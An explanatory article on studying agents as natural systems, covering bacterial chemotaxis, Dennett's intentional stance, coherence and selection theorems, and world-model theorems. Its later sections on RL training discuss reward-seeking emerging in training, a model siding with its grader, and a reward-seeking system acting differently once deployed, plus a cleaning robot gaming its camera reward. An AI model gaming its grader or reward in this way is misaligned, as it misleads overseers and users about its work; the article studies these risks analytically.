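# Agency as a natural phenomenon: studying agents the way physics and biology study their subjects

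## What it means to study agents as natural systems

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a way that tends to bring about particular outcomes. People and other animals are agents, and so are some firms and computer programs. Some researchers now propose to study all of them together as physical systems, much as physicists study gases and biologists study cells. They hope to find regularities that hold whatever an agent is made of. A simple example of an agent is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims toward sugar.

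A swimming bacterium is too small to compare the sugar at its front with the sugar at its back, so it compares concentrations over time. It moves in nearly straight runs, separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a new direction. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, describe how the cell's signalling system lengthens the runs when conditions improve and shortens them when conditions get worse. The cell can make this comparison because a slow chemical change to its receptors records recent conditions. The tumbles don't aim the cell at the sugar, but runs toward the sugar last longer, so over many runs the cell reaches it.

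Goal-directedness, as the term is used here, is the tendency to reach the same outcome from different starting points and by different means, despite disturbance. If someone moves sugar to the other side of a dish, the bacteria swimming toward it change course. A stone falling down a hillside also reaches the same place, the valley floor, from many starting points, but it doesn't vary how it gets there. A ledge stops it for good, even where a small move sideways would let it fall further. Nothing inside the stone registers where the low ground lies or alters its motion accordingly. This idea of goal-directedness is old. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), a paper on goals in biology, takes from the psychologist William James a definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. On that definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and the bacterium has a little of it.

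### The proposal and its vocabulary

Agents already exist in large numbers. Evolution produced organisms, competition shaped markets and firms, and engineers now train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. If such different processes keep producing systems with similar internal structure, there should be a general reason that researchers could try to prove or measure. Modularity may be one such similarity, since organisms consist of fairly separate parts and trained networks appear to as well. However, nobody yet has a satisfactory measure of how modular a system is.

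Researchers in this area take most of their terms from decision theory and information theory. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or its observations can come from. For a bacterium swimming toward sugar, that means the water and whatever is in it. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The bacterium's policy might be to keep swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumble when it falls.

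A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose an animal's utility is the number of berries it eats. It can visit a reliable bush that always has four berries, or a risky bush that has ten half the time and none otherwise. The risky bush has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes there. An animal that always picks the reliable bush gets, on average, one berry fewer per visit than it could. This shortfall from the best achievable performance is called regret.

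Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If sugar is equally likely to lie to the left or to the right, the entropy of its position is one bit. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. A sensor that indicates the correct side nine times in ten leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits about the sugar. A sensor that is right only half the time carries none.

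A world model is information inside an agent that predicts how its environment responds to actions. When an experimenter blocks a corridor in a maze, a rat can choose a detour if it has learned the layout, but not if it has only memorised a sequence of turns. It is unsettled whether a bacterium has a world model. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call it debatable whether a bacterium crossing a gradient represents its environment at all.

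Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A cleaning robot rewarded in training for recording little dirt on its camera might learn to point the camera at the ceiling. It would be competent at something other than what its owner wanted. Worry about more capable versions of that robot motivated much of the work described here, including that of the proposal's best-known advocate.

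### From bacteria and markets to a research programme

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, came to the idea of studying agents as natural systems partly through systems biology, as he told Daniel Filan in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Biologists describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but they model the cell with equations for chemical concentrations and an occasional feedback loop. Wentworth could find no method for deriving the bacterium's goal or world model from those equations. He saw the same gap in neural networks, where researchers can read every number but learn very little from the numbers alone.

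The other direction was finance. According to the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably make free money in a financial market. Under the assumptions of the coherence theorems, a family of results in decision theory, a system behaves as an expected-utility maximiser if no sequence of trades is certain to lose it money. This suggests that a market has a utility function, and Wentworth looked for it. Instead he found a result from economics, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not have one.

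A market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function over its total holdings. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and after a period of trading they hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on the trades they made along the way, because different trades enrich different people. After one history they might accept two for one, and after another, one for one. If traders who like Apple gained most of the wealth, Apple will have the higher price. A utility function over total holdings would fix a single rate for 150 and 150. The coherence theorems assume, without stating it, that preferences do not depend on the path taken, and markets violate that assumption.

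This episode is Wentworth's best argument for his method, because a real system's failure to fit the mathematics of ideal agents exposed an assumption that the mathematics needed. It also bears on Filan's objection that a very powerful AI would surely resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles *E. coli*. Wentworth agreed that ideal agents matter as a limiting case that real ones approach, but replied that people need hints about what the ideal looks like before they can write down the right mathematics, and that real agents provide those hints. This assumes that bacteria, markets and future AI systems approach the same limit, which is one of the things such a science would have to establish.

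In *The Plan*, a December 2021 post, Wentworth contrasted this approach with earlier work in agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are. That field had developed largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By his account, MIRI's researchers usually began by listing properties that a safe and very capable AI should have, such as keeping its values stable when it rewrites its own code and accepting correction. They then looked for mathematics that would give an AI those properties.

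Wentworth's main example is tiling agents, the problem of agents that build copies of themselves. MIRI posed it in terms of formal logic: one proof system has to prove things about its successor, so that a guarantee about the first AI carries over to the next. Wentworth saw the same problem as a baseline model of evolution. If agents that copy themselves exactly are then allowed small copying errors, the result is mutation and selection, which can be compared with how real populations evolve. He argued that nobody trying to understand evolution would begin with proof systems, or choose MIRI's proof-based decision theories to explain how *E. coli* makes its choices. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find, since biology, economics and machine learning supply data for it, and more useful, since it would cover more kinds of agent.

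This is a critic's summary of a varied body of work, and Wentworth added that MIRI was still the best organisation at this sort of research. Starting from desiderata can be reasonable, as when an engineer designs a bridge to carry a certain load. But a list of desirable properties gives little indication of whether its concepts are the right ones, which a study of existing agents might provide. Progress has been slower than Wentworth hoped. In 2021 he expected the field to acquire a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years. His 2025 update to *The Plan* reported one firm mathematical foothold and described the search for the next as wide open.

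In his August 2025 post *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair also describes his subject as a real-world phenomenon, but his method is almost entirely mathematical. He thinks this works because what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of. He compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing needed some experience of calculation to form the concept of computation, but he did not need experiments to prove his 1936 theorems about what machines can and cannot compute. Altair believes that researchers have already seen enough agents and now need to understand the information they have. He grants that they do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. This weakens the comparison, because computability became a matter of pure proof only once Turing and others had a definition that worked. Readers disputed his view that the field can do without experiments,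 and Wentworth's programme relies on checking theory against real systems.

### Is agency in the system or in the description?

A science of agents needs a way to decide what counts as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential answer in *True Believers* (1981), where he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the thing will do what it was designed to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs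 to get what it wants.

Predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires works on people nearly all the time, and to some extent on birds, clams, chess computers and even thermostats. Because the strategy seems to work on too much, Dennett considered the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move, but everyone knew that already, so the ascribed belief and desire add no predictive power. The same is true of a stone on a hillside, whose path follows from gravity and friction.

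Dennett argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He was answering the objection that the stance makes agency a product of ignorance, since a good enough physicist would never need it. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers her telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human who hears her side of the call predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including those of a car braking miles away. If the Martian does not see that countless other sequences of movements would have led to the same dinner, it has missed something real about human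 behaviour.

Dennett made "something real" more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few errors, a shorter message can state the pattern and then list the exceptions. By the entropy formula above, the exceptions take about 73 bits when one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 bits when one in four is wrong. When half are wrong, they take the full 900 bits, and no pattern remains. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. On this view, beliefs and goals are real in the way a centre of gravity is real. Nobody will find one by opening the object up, but it is useful for describing the object.

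An as-if agent is a system whose behaviour we can usefully predict by ascribing goals to it, whether or not it has any. Some philosophers give this usefulness more weight. For example, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies Dennett's criterion and treats such usefulness as at least good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that four conditions philosophers have set for agency each depend on choices an observer makes before predicting anything. The conditions are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

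- An observer can draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or around its last few layers.
- Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal account.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees" perfectly, so some extra principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
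- A fixed policy looks adaptive to someone who counts any change in output, and unchanging to someone who notes that the same input always yields the same action.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli had reached a similar view in *Agency in Physics* (2020). A gas in a cylinder contracts the same way whether a person or the wind pushes the piston. On his account, an "agent" is any system whose physical links the description leaves out.

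*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency could not be an objective feature of a system if it depended on a reference frame, and instead looks for a criterion in how the system processes information. The objection seems too strong. A passenger's speed also depends on whether one measures it from the platform or the train, yet everyone who uses the same reference point gets the same number. But physicists have exact rules for converting one measurement of speed into the other, and no such rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their case is purely philosophical and that a frame still needs a precise definition. For now, a claim to have measured agency means little unless it comes with the boundary and candidate goals that the measurement assumed.

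Bourrat and Barron advise biologists to separate whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether explaining it in terms of goals is useful. To answer the first question, they imagine moving it at random within its normal surroundings and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell or a beehive would, but a gene or a heart would not, because it works only in a particular place within a larger whole. It is still plainly useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Explanations in terms of goals can also mislead. Biologists once held that worker bees exist to serve their queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. The test does not settle whether markets or neural networks are candidates for having goals, since Bourrat and Barron confine it to living systems.

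Different descriptions of one system can also lead to different predictions, and evidence can then help decide between them. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) uses the example of the slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds short paths through mazes. In Hallgren's reconstruction, a control theorist sees feedback loops and expects no learning from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist sees cooperating regions with local goals and expects the organism to cope with disturbances it has never met. A cognitive scientist denies that it is an agent and expects nothing it gains in one maze to carry over to another. Experiments could test these predictions, but Hallgren derives them from each field's literature and reports no new experiments.

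### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theorems appeal to people concerned with future AI because they cover every system that meets their assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. But a theorem doesn't establish whether any actual system meets its assumptions. As the market example shows, an assumption can go unnoticed until somebody compares the result with a real case.

Physical theory can set limits that apply to every agent, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a memory. Those limits apply to cells and computer chips, but also to things with no goals, so physics alone may not distinguish agents from other things.

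Organisms are agents that no one designed to fit a theory, and experimenters can test their goal-directedness by putting obstacles in their way. But all known life shares a common ancestry, so a feature found in all organisms could reflect shared inheritance rather than a law of agency.

A researcher can read every number inside an AI system, change one of them and run the system again from the same state, which a biologist cannot do with a cat. Wentworth's 2025 update suggests training networks of different designs on different data about the physical world and looking for what they all come to represent. Researchers need to choose the data carefully, since two networks trained on text and pictures made by people may share a concept because people have it.

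## Theory: which goals survive selection

A selection theorem states what internal structure or goals a selection process favours in some class of environments. The process might be evolution, the training of a neural network or competition between firms. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to find better theorems of this kind, so that people could infer something about an agent from the process that produced it. A selection theorem may state only what the best-performing agents have in common, without mentioning selection, which leaves open whether evolution or training would find them.

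### What kind of thing is a goal?

Wentworth wants these theorems to reveal an agent's "type signature". In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature because both take a number and return a number. An agent's type signature would specify what kind of object its goals and beliefs are, what inputs they take, and how they relate to the cells or circuits that the agent is made of.

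Theorists usually model a goal as a utility function, but they disagree about its inputs. Some apply it to the outcomes of bets, and others to states of the world or to whole histories. Wentworth thinks human goals apply to variables in a person's own world model. For example, someone may want a friend to be happy, but they can only infer the friend's happiness from what they see and hear.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to the programme, uses floor-cleaning robots to show why type signatures matter. One robot prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it applies and removes polish forever. It also treats the latest camera image as the state of the world, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it behaves as though it were there. A designer who keeps the better prototype each time will end up with robots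 that have neither fault. But what selection favours depends on the environment. Treating the image as the world would work well for an agent that plays Pac-Man, because the screen shows everything the player needs to know.

### The money pump

The best-known selection theorems are the coherence theorems, and the simplest argument behind them is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin for any swap it prefers. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts all three offers and ends with A again, three coins poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

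A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar. The agent can rule out such losses only if the prices it will pay follow the rules of probability. Defenders of coherence theorems conclude that an agent that avoids guaranteed losses will act as if it maximised expected utility.

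The conclusion depends on several assumptions about preferences, which a reviewer of Wentworth's post, writing as DragonGod, set out.

- Preferences are complete: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- They are fixed. Someone who likes coffee in the morning and tea in the evening may pay to swap one for the other twice a day without making any mistake.
- They are path-independent, so how the agent came to hold an option makes no difference to what it would trade for it. Markets, as Wentworth found, violate this assumption.

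The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in an exchange with Wentworth that the argument also needs something like money, which the agent spends but does not value for its own sake. Otherwise an observer could explain the three swaps by supposing that the agent enjoys swapping. Any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories, so saying that an agent has one predicts nothing.

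Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument shows only that the agent's strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some, and not that selection will remove it. An animal with circular preferences among three foods loses nothing if it never meets them in the order that would exploit it. If it does lose a little, a mutation that fixes the problem might never arise, or might do more harm than good.

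Riley Harris's summary of philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that AI systems will avoid exploitation, the second is that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and the third is that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. The money pump is relevant only to the second claim. Evidence for the first would have to come from the training process and the environment.

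### A committee with no utility function

Some systems avoid being exploited without a utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth modelled them as committees of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee makes a trade only if at least one member gains and no member loses.

A committee of two members has three options, with utilities A = (1, 3), B = (3, 1) and C = (0, 2), where member 1's utility is written first. The committee moves from C to A because both members gain. It never moves from C to B, because member 2 would lose, or between A and B, because one member would lose. It therefore ends at A if it starts at C, but stays at B if it starts there.

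No single utility function describes these choices. The committee refuses to swap A for B or B for A, so A and B would need equal utility. The same is true of B and C. A and C would then have equal utility too, but the committee does swap C for A. Its preferences are incomplete because, given A and B, it neither prefers one to the other nor treats them as equally good.

However, nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every trade makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of trades can return the committee to where it began. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth and David Lorell, recounts that Wentworth also argued the converse, that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as such a committee. If he is right, a bacterium or a person could be immune to money pumps and still have several goals that can't be combined into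 a single number.

The veto is essential to this result. Suppose a committee of three votes by majority instead. One member ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although no member has circular preferences, the committee does, and a trader can exploit them. So finding several subagents in a brain or a neural network would not show that it avoids exploitation. Researchers would also need to know how the subagents settle their disagreements.

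The result is narrower than the coherence theorems. According to a later review, *Why Subagents?* covers only choices between guaranteed outcomes, and choices between gambles are much harder to handle. The review also calls for evidence on whether bacteria or trained networks contain subagents, which the mathematics cannot supply.

### Would the committee commit itself?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argued against the committee model. They said that agents with incomplete preferences can often gain by committing in advance to act as if their preferences were complete.

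Adding a fourth option, D = (2, 0), to the example shows how. Suppose the committee is equally likely to start at C with an offer of B, or at D with an offer of A. Member 2 vetoes the first trade and member 1 vetoes the second, so each member gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. If they had agreed beforehand to accept either offer, each would get 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2. A committee that keeps to this agreement acts as if it maximised the sum of its members' utilities, which is a single utility function.

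The utility function the members settle on depends on the offers they expect. If the offer at C were nine times as likely as the offer at D, always accepting both would give member 2 an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, relative to refusing both, and member 2 would reject the deal. Both members could still gain by always accepting the offer at D and accepting the offer at C one time in five. Member 2 would then gain 0.12 on average and member 1 0.44. That policy fits a utility function that gives member 2's interests three times the weight of member 1's. So even if selection favours complete preferences, we cannot tell from this argument alone which ones it favours.

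*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses whether competition would push systems toward such agreements. One speaker says competition obviously removes systems that others can drain of resources, but nothing comparable removes path-dependent preferences. The other replies that path-dependent systems pass up gains, and that very capable AI systems would not pass up free gains. The first speaker's view seems better suited to evolution and ordinary markets, where a missed gain matters only if a competitor takes it. The second speaker's view requires a system that can foresee the offers and commit itself in advance, which a bacterium cannot do.

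The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the coherence argument more directly in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no existing theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B and is not indifferent between them either, but prefers A to a slightly damaged copy of A. It might swap A for B, and then B for the damaged copy, ending up worse off than when it started. Thornley's answer is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule remembers giving up A and refuses the damaged copy, so it avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete.

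Thornley's rule and the committee's agreement address different losses. The rule stops an agent from ending up with something worse than an option it had already turned down. The agreement gives the agent a gain on average across situations it has not yet faced, and an agent can miss that gain even if it makes no bad choice in any single situation. Thornley's argument therefore refutes the claim that incomplete preferences always lead to certain loss, but capable planners may still have a reason to make their preferences more complete.

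### When selection acts on copies

Money pumps and committees concern one agent's choices. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection, using Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo's 2011 theory of evolution. An AI agent exists in many copies that share a policy. In each situation, a copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. Users reward one choice or the other, and rewarded copies multiply. All the copies face the same state of the world at the same time, so users reward the same choice in all of them.

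Suppose users reward completing the task in 70% of periods and following the rule in the rest. Each rewarded copy leaves three copies, and the others leave none. A lineage whose copies always complete the task triples each period until users first reward following the rule, and then it dies out. If instead 70% of its copies complete the task and 30% follow the rule, the lineage grows by a factor of 2.1 in periods when users reward the task and shrinks to 0.9 of its size in the others. Its long-run growth factor is about 1.63 per period, compared with 1.5 for an even split and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. In this case, the fastest-growing lineage is the one whose split matches how often users reward each choice.

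Always completing the task still yields more *expected* copies: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per period, against 1.74 for the 70–30 mixture. An agent that maximised expected copies would therefore always complete the task, and its lineage would almost certainly disappear. Because all copies face the same conditions, selection here favours maximising the expected logarithm of growth. The Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on repeated bets, rests on the same mathematics, and Wentworth counts it among the existing selection theorems. If each copy faced independent conditions, selection would favour always completing the task, even with the same rewards.

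### Is "agent" the right category?

DragonGod compared selection theorems with a result about sorting. On any computer, a method that sorts n items by comparing two at a time needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Three items have six possible orders, and two yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only four, so the worst case requires a third. A similarly general theorem about agents would apply to AI systems that nobody has designed yet. But the sorting theorem does not apply to a program that sorts numbers by counting how often each one occurs, because it never compares two of them.

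Theorems about agents might fail to cover trained AI systems in the same way. DragonGod's example is a base language model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It is powerful but does not obviously have goals. DragonGod suggested widening the programme to cover "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces. This would include language models, but also sorting programs and decimal approximations to the square root of 2, and it is hard to see what interesting structure they would all share.

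In the same discussion, the commenter Charlie Steiner expected people to choose the form of a model of human preferences according to what they wanted to use it for. Wentworth replied that the form is a fact about the system, not something we choose. His example was a forecast with two separate peaks, which is misleading to summarise as a single number. If a parcel is equally likely to be at either of two depots 100 kilometres apart, its average position is midway between them, where the parcel certainly is not.

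This reply supports DragonGod's worry as much as it answers it. If the form of a system's goals is a fact about the system, then whether it has goals at all is also a fact about it, and a theorem that assumes goals cannot show that it has any. The reply also conflicts with Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on the observer's frame, unless one form of description works better than the others across many frames.

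### How traits spread in training

Theories of training can avoid part of this dispute, because describing what training makes more common doesn't require first deciding whether the system is an agent. Most of them concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and an automatic procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theorem about whole policies. It extends singular learning theory, which weighs performance against complexity. Roughly, that theory gives a group of similar policies the score

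nL + λ log n,

where lower is better, n is the amount of experience, L is the regret, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the policy's complexity. Suppose a simple policy has L = 0.1 and λ = 2, and a complex one has L = 0.01 and λ = 10. With 100 units of experience, the simple policy scores about 19 and the complex one about 47, so the theory favours the simple one. With 1,000 units, the scores are about 114 and 79, and the complex policy wins.

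The theorem is about an idealised probability distribution over policies, but real training adjusts one network step by step. The paper therefore tested the prediction on a program learning to act in a small grid world. The program improved in stages, and at each stage its regret fell sharply while its complexity rose.

Other researchers follow single traits, such as a habit of thinking about how one's answers will be graded. If a share p of a model's attempts show a trait, the simplest equation from population genetics is

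change in p = rate × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for a trait that appears in 1% of attempts and 0.25 for one that appears in half of them, so the same reward advantage spreads the more common trait about 25 times as fast. A useful trait that the model almost never shows may barely spread before training ends.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to the training of a language model. Its developers could predict how behaviours would change during RL more accurately when they combined how common each behaviour was beforehand with its advantage under the reward function. For the reward R itself they used

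dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant of the training method and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's different answers to a prompt receive. If every answer earns the same reward, σ is zero and training has nothing to select. The developers fitted the constant on one training run. Across 318 runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual gains in each component of the reward was 0.79. This is good evidence that selection equations can forecast training in one developer's system, though it does not establish that the same constant would work elsewhere.

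*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can find the pressure behind an unwanted trait and change it. The paper reports tests of the framework on several RL pipelines.

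An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose an AI system makes 100 training attempts in each environment. A trick that works in only one environment can be practiced in only 100 attempts, however many environments there are. A strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards and producing it, can be practiced in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments and in 100,000 if there are 1,000.

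The toy model describes this contest with three kinds of quantity: how much better reward-seeking does at the start, how fast each approach improves with practice, and how much learning in one environment carries over to others. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it needed before it dominated. This result assumes that reward-seeking performs better on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly never helps a reward-seeker do it, which its author calls probably unrealistic.

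A commenter on *Physics of RL* also objected that arithmetic is useful across many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour any broadly useful skill, so whether it favours reward-seeking in particular depends on what else the model could learn. Experimental results so far are mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with the grader, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

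All of these theories predict which behaviour will spread, but very different motives can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that wants to help its users and one that wants high marks will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards helpful ones, so training does not favour either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that two such systems could act very differently once deployed. It adds that selection models leave out reflection, so they cannot predict what happens when a system reconsiders and changes its own goals.

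## Theory: when competent behaviour requires a model of the world

Good performance reveals little about what an agent wants but may reveal more about what it knows. Since at least 1970, theorists have tried to prove that a competent agent must have a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies the case where the system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. It defines an optimal regulator as one that minimises the entropy of the outcome. Its good regulator theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

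For the proof, suppose that in cold weather a regulator sometimes takes an action that makes a room warm and sometimes one that makes it cool, and that overall the room is warm 60% of the time. The entropy of the outcome is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose the warming action more often, so that the room was warm 70% of the time, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. In any one state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can settle on one of them without raising the entropy.

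Such a regulator maps each state of the system to an action, and for this reason Conant and Ashby called it a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must also form models of its environment, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently. They acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model in their sense.

This conclusion is much weaker than the word "model" suggests. A window blind nailed shut keeps a room equally dark in all weather, so the entropy of the light level is zero. By Conant and Ashby's definitions, the blind is an optimal regulator and a model of the weather, although its position never changes. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that their definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem isn't even evidence that competent agents need one. The theorem's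 standard of success is also odd. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350°F counts as a good regulator, because the temperature hardly varies.

A comment on Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper because Conant and Ashby did not clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment, but keeps low entropy as the aim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) rework the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, partly because artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

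### Reading a model from an agent's choices

A stronger result requires tasks that a constant policy cannot perform and a definition of "model" that includes prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supplies both. The paper responds to a dispute in robotics. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing its surroundings.

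The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with a fixed probability that depends on the old state and the action. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must be achieved now, on the next step or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible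 chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn that number from the robot's choices alone. The observer asks for ten pushes, with the robot returning to the door after each one, and accepts either at most k openings or more than k. The robot's first action must be to commit to one of these results, by pressing a blue button for "at most k" or a red button for "more than k". The observer repeats the request for different values of k.

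A perfect agent presses red when k is 0, 1 or 2, because the chance of more than two openings is 0.62. It presses blue when k is 3 or higher, because the chance of at most three openings is 0.65. The switch comes at k = 3, the median number of openings, so the observer's estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes the switch comes at k = 30, and the estimate improves to 0.295. The observer doesn't need to look inside the robot or watch it push the door. By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, the observer can recover the whole world model.

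An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k. But it can't be far wrong, because aiming for a result that is much less likely would cost it too much success. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A goal with 100 pushes has depth 201, since each push adds two subgoals (return to the door, then get the result) and the first action adds one. With δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.048. An agent with δ = 0.9 might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, and the bound rises to 0.145. If it kept the same δ on goals with 10,000 pushes, the bound would fall to 0.0145. Even a weak agent must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it keeps the same δ on long enough goals.

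The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If a push breaks the door once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of any breakage in 100 pushes is only about 10%, so a perfect agent will always bet on "at most k" breakages, exactly as it would if the door could never break.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method could do better for agents that need to succeed only on their next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it presses the left button whether the left and right buttons work with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, and an observer can learn nothing about those effects from the agent's choices.

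Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the mean error in the transition probabilities they recovered from the agents.

| Maximum goal depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
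|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |

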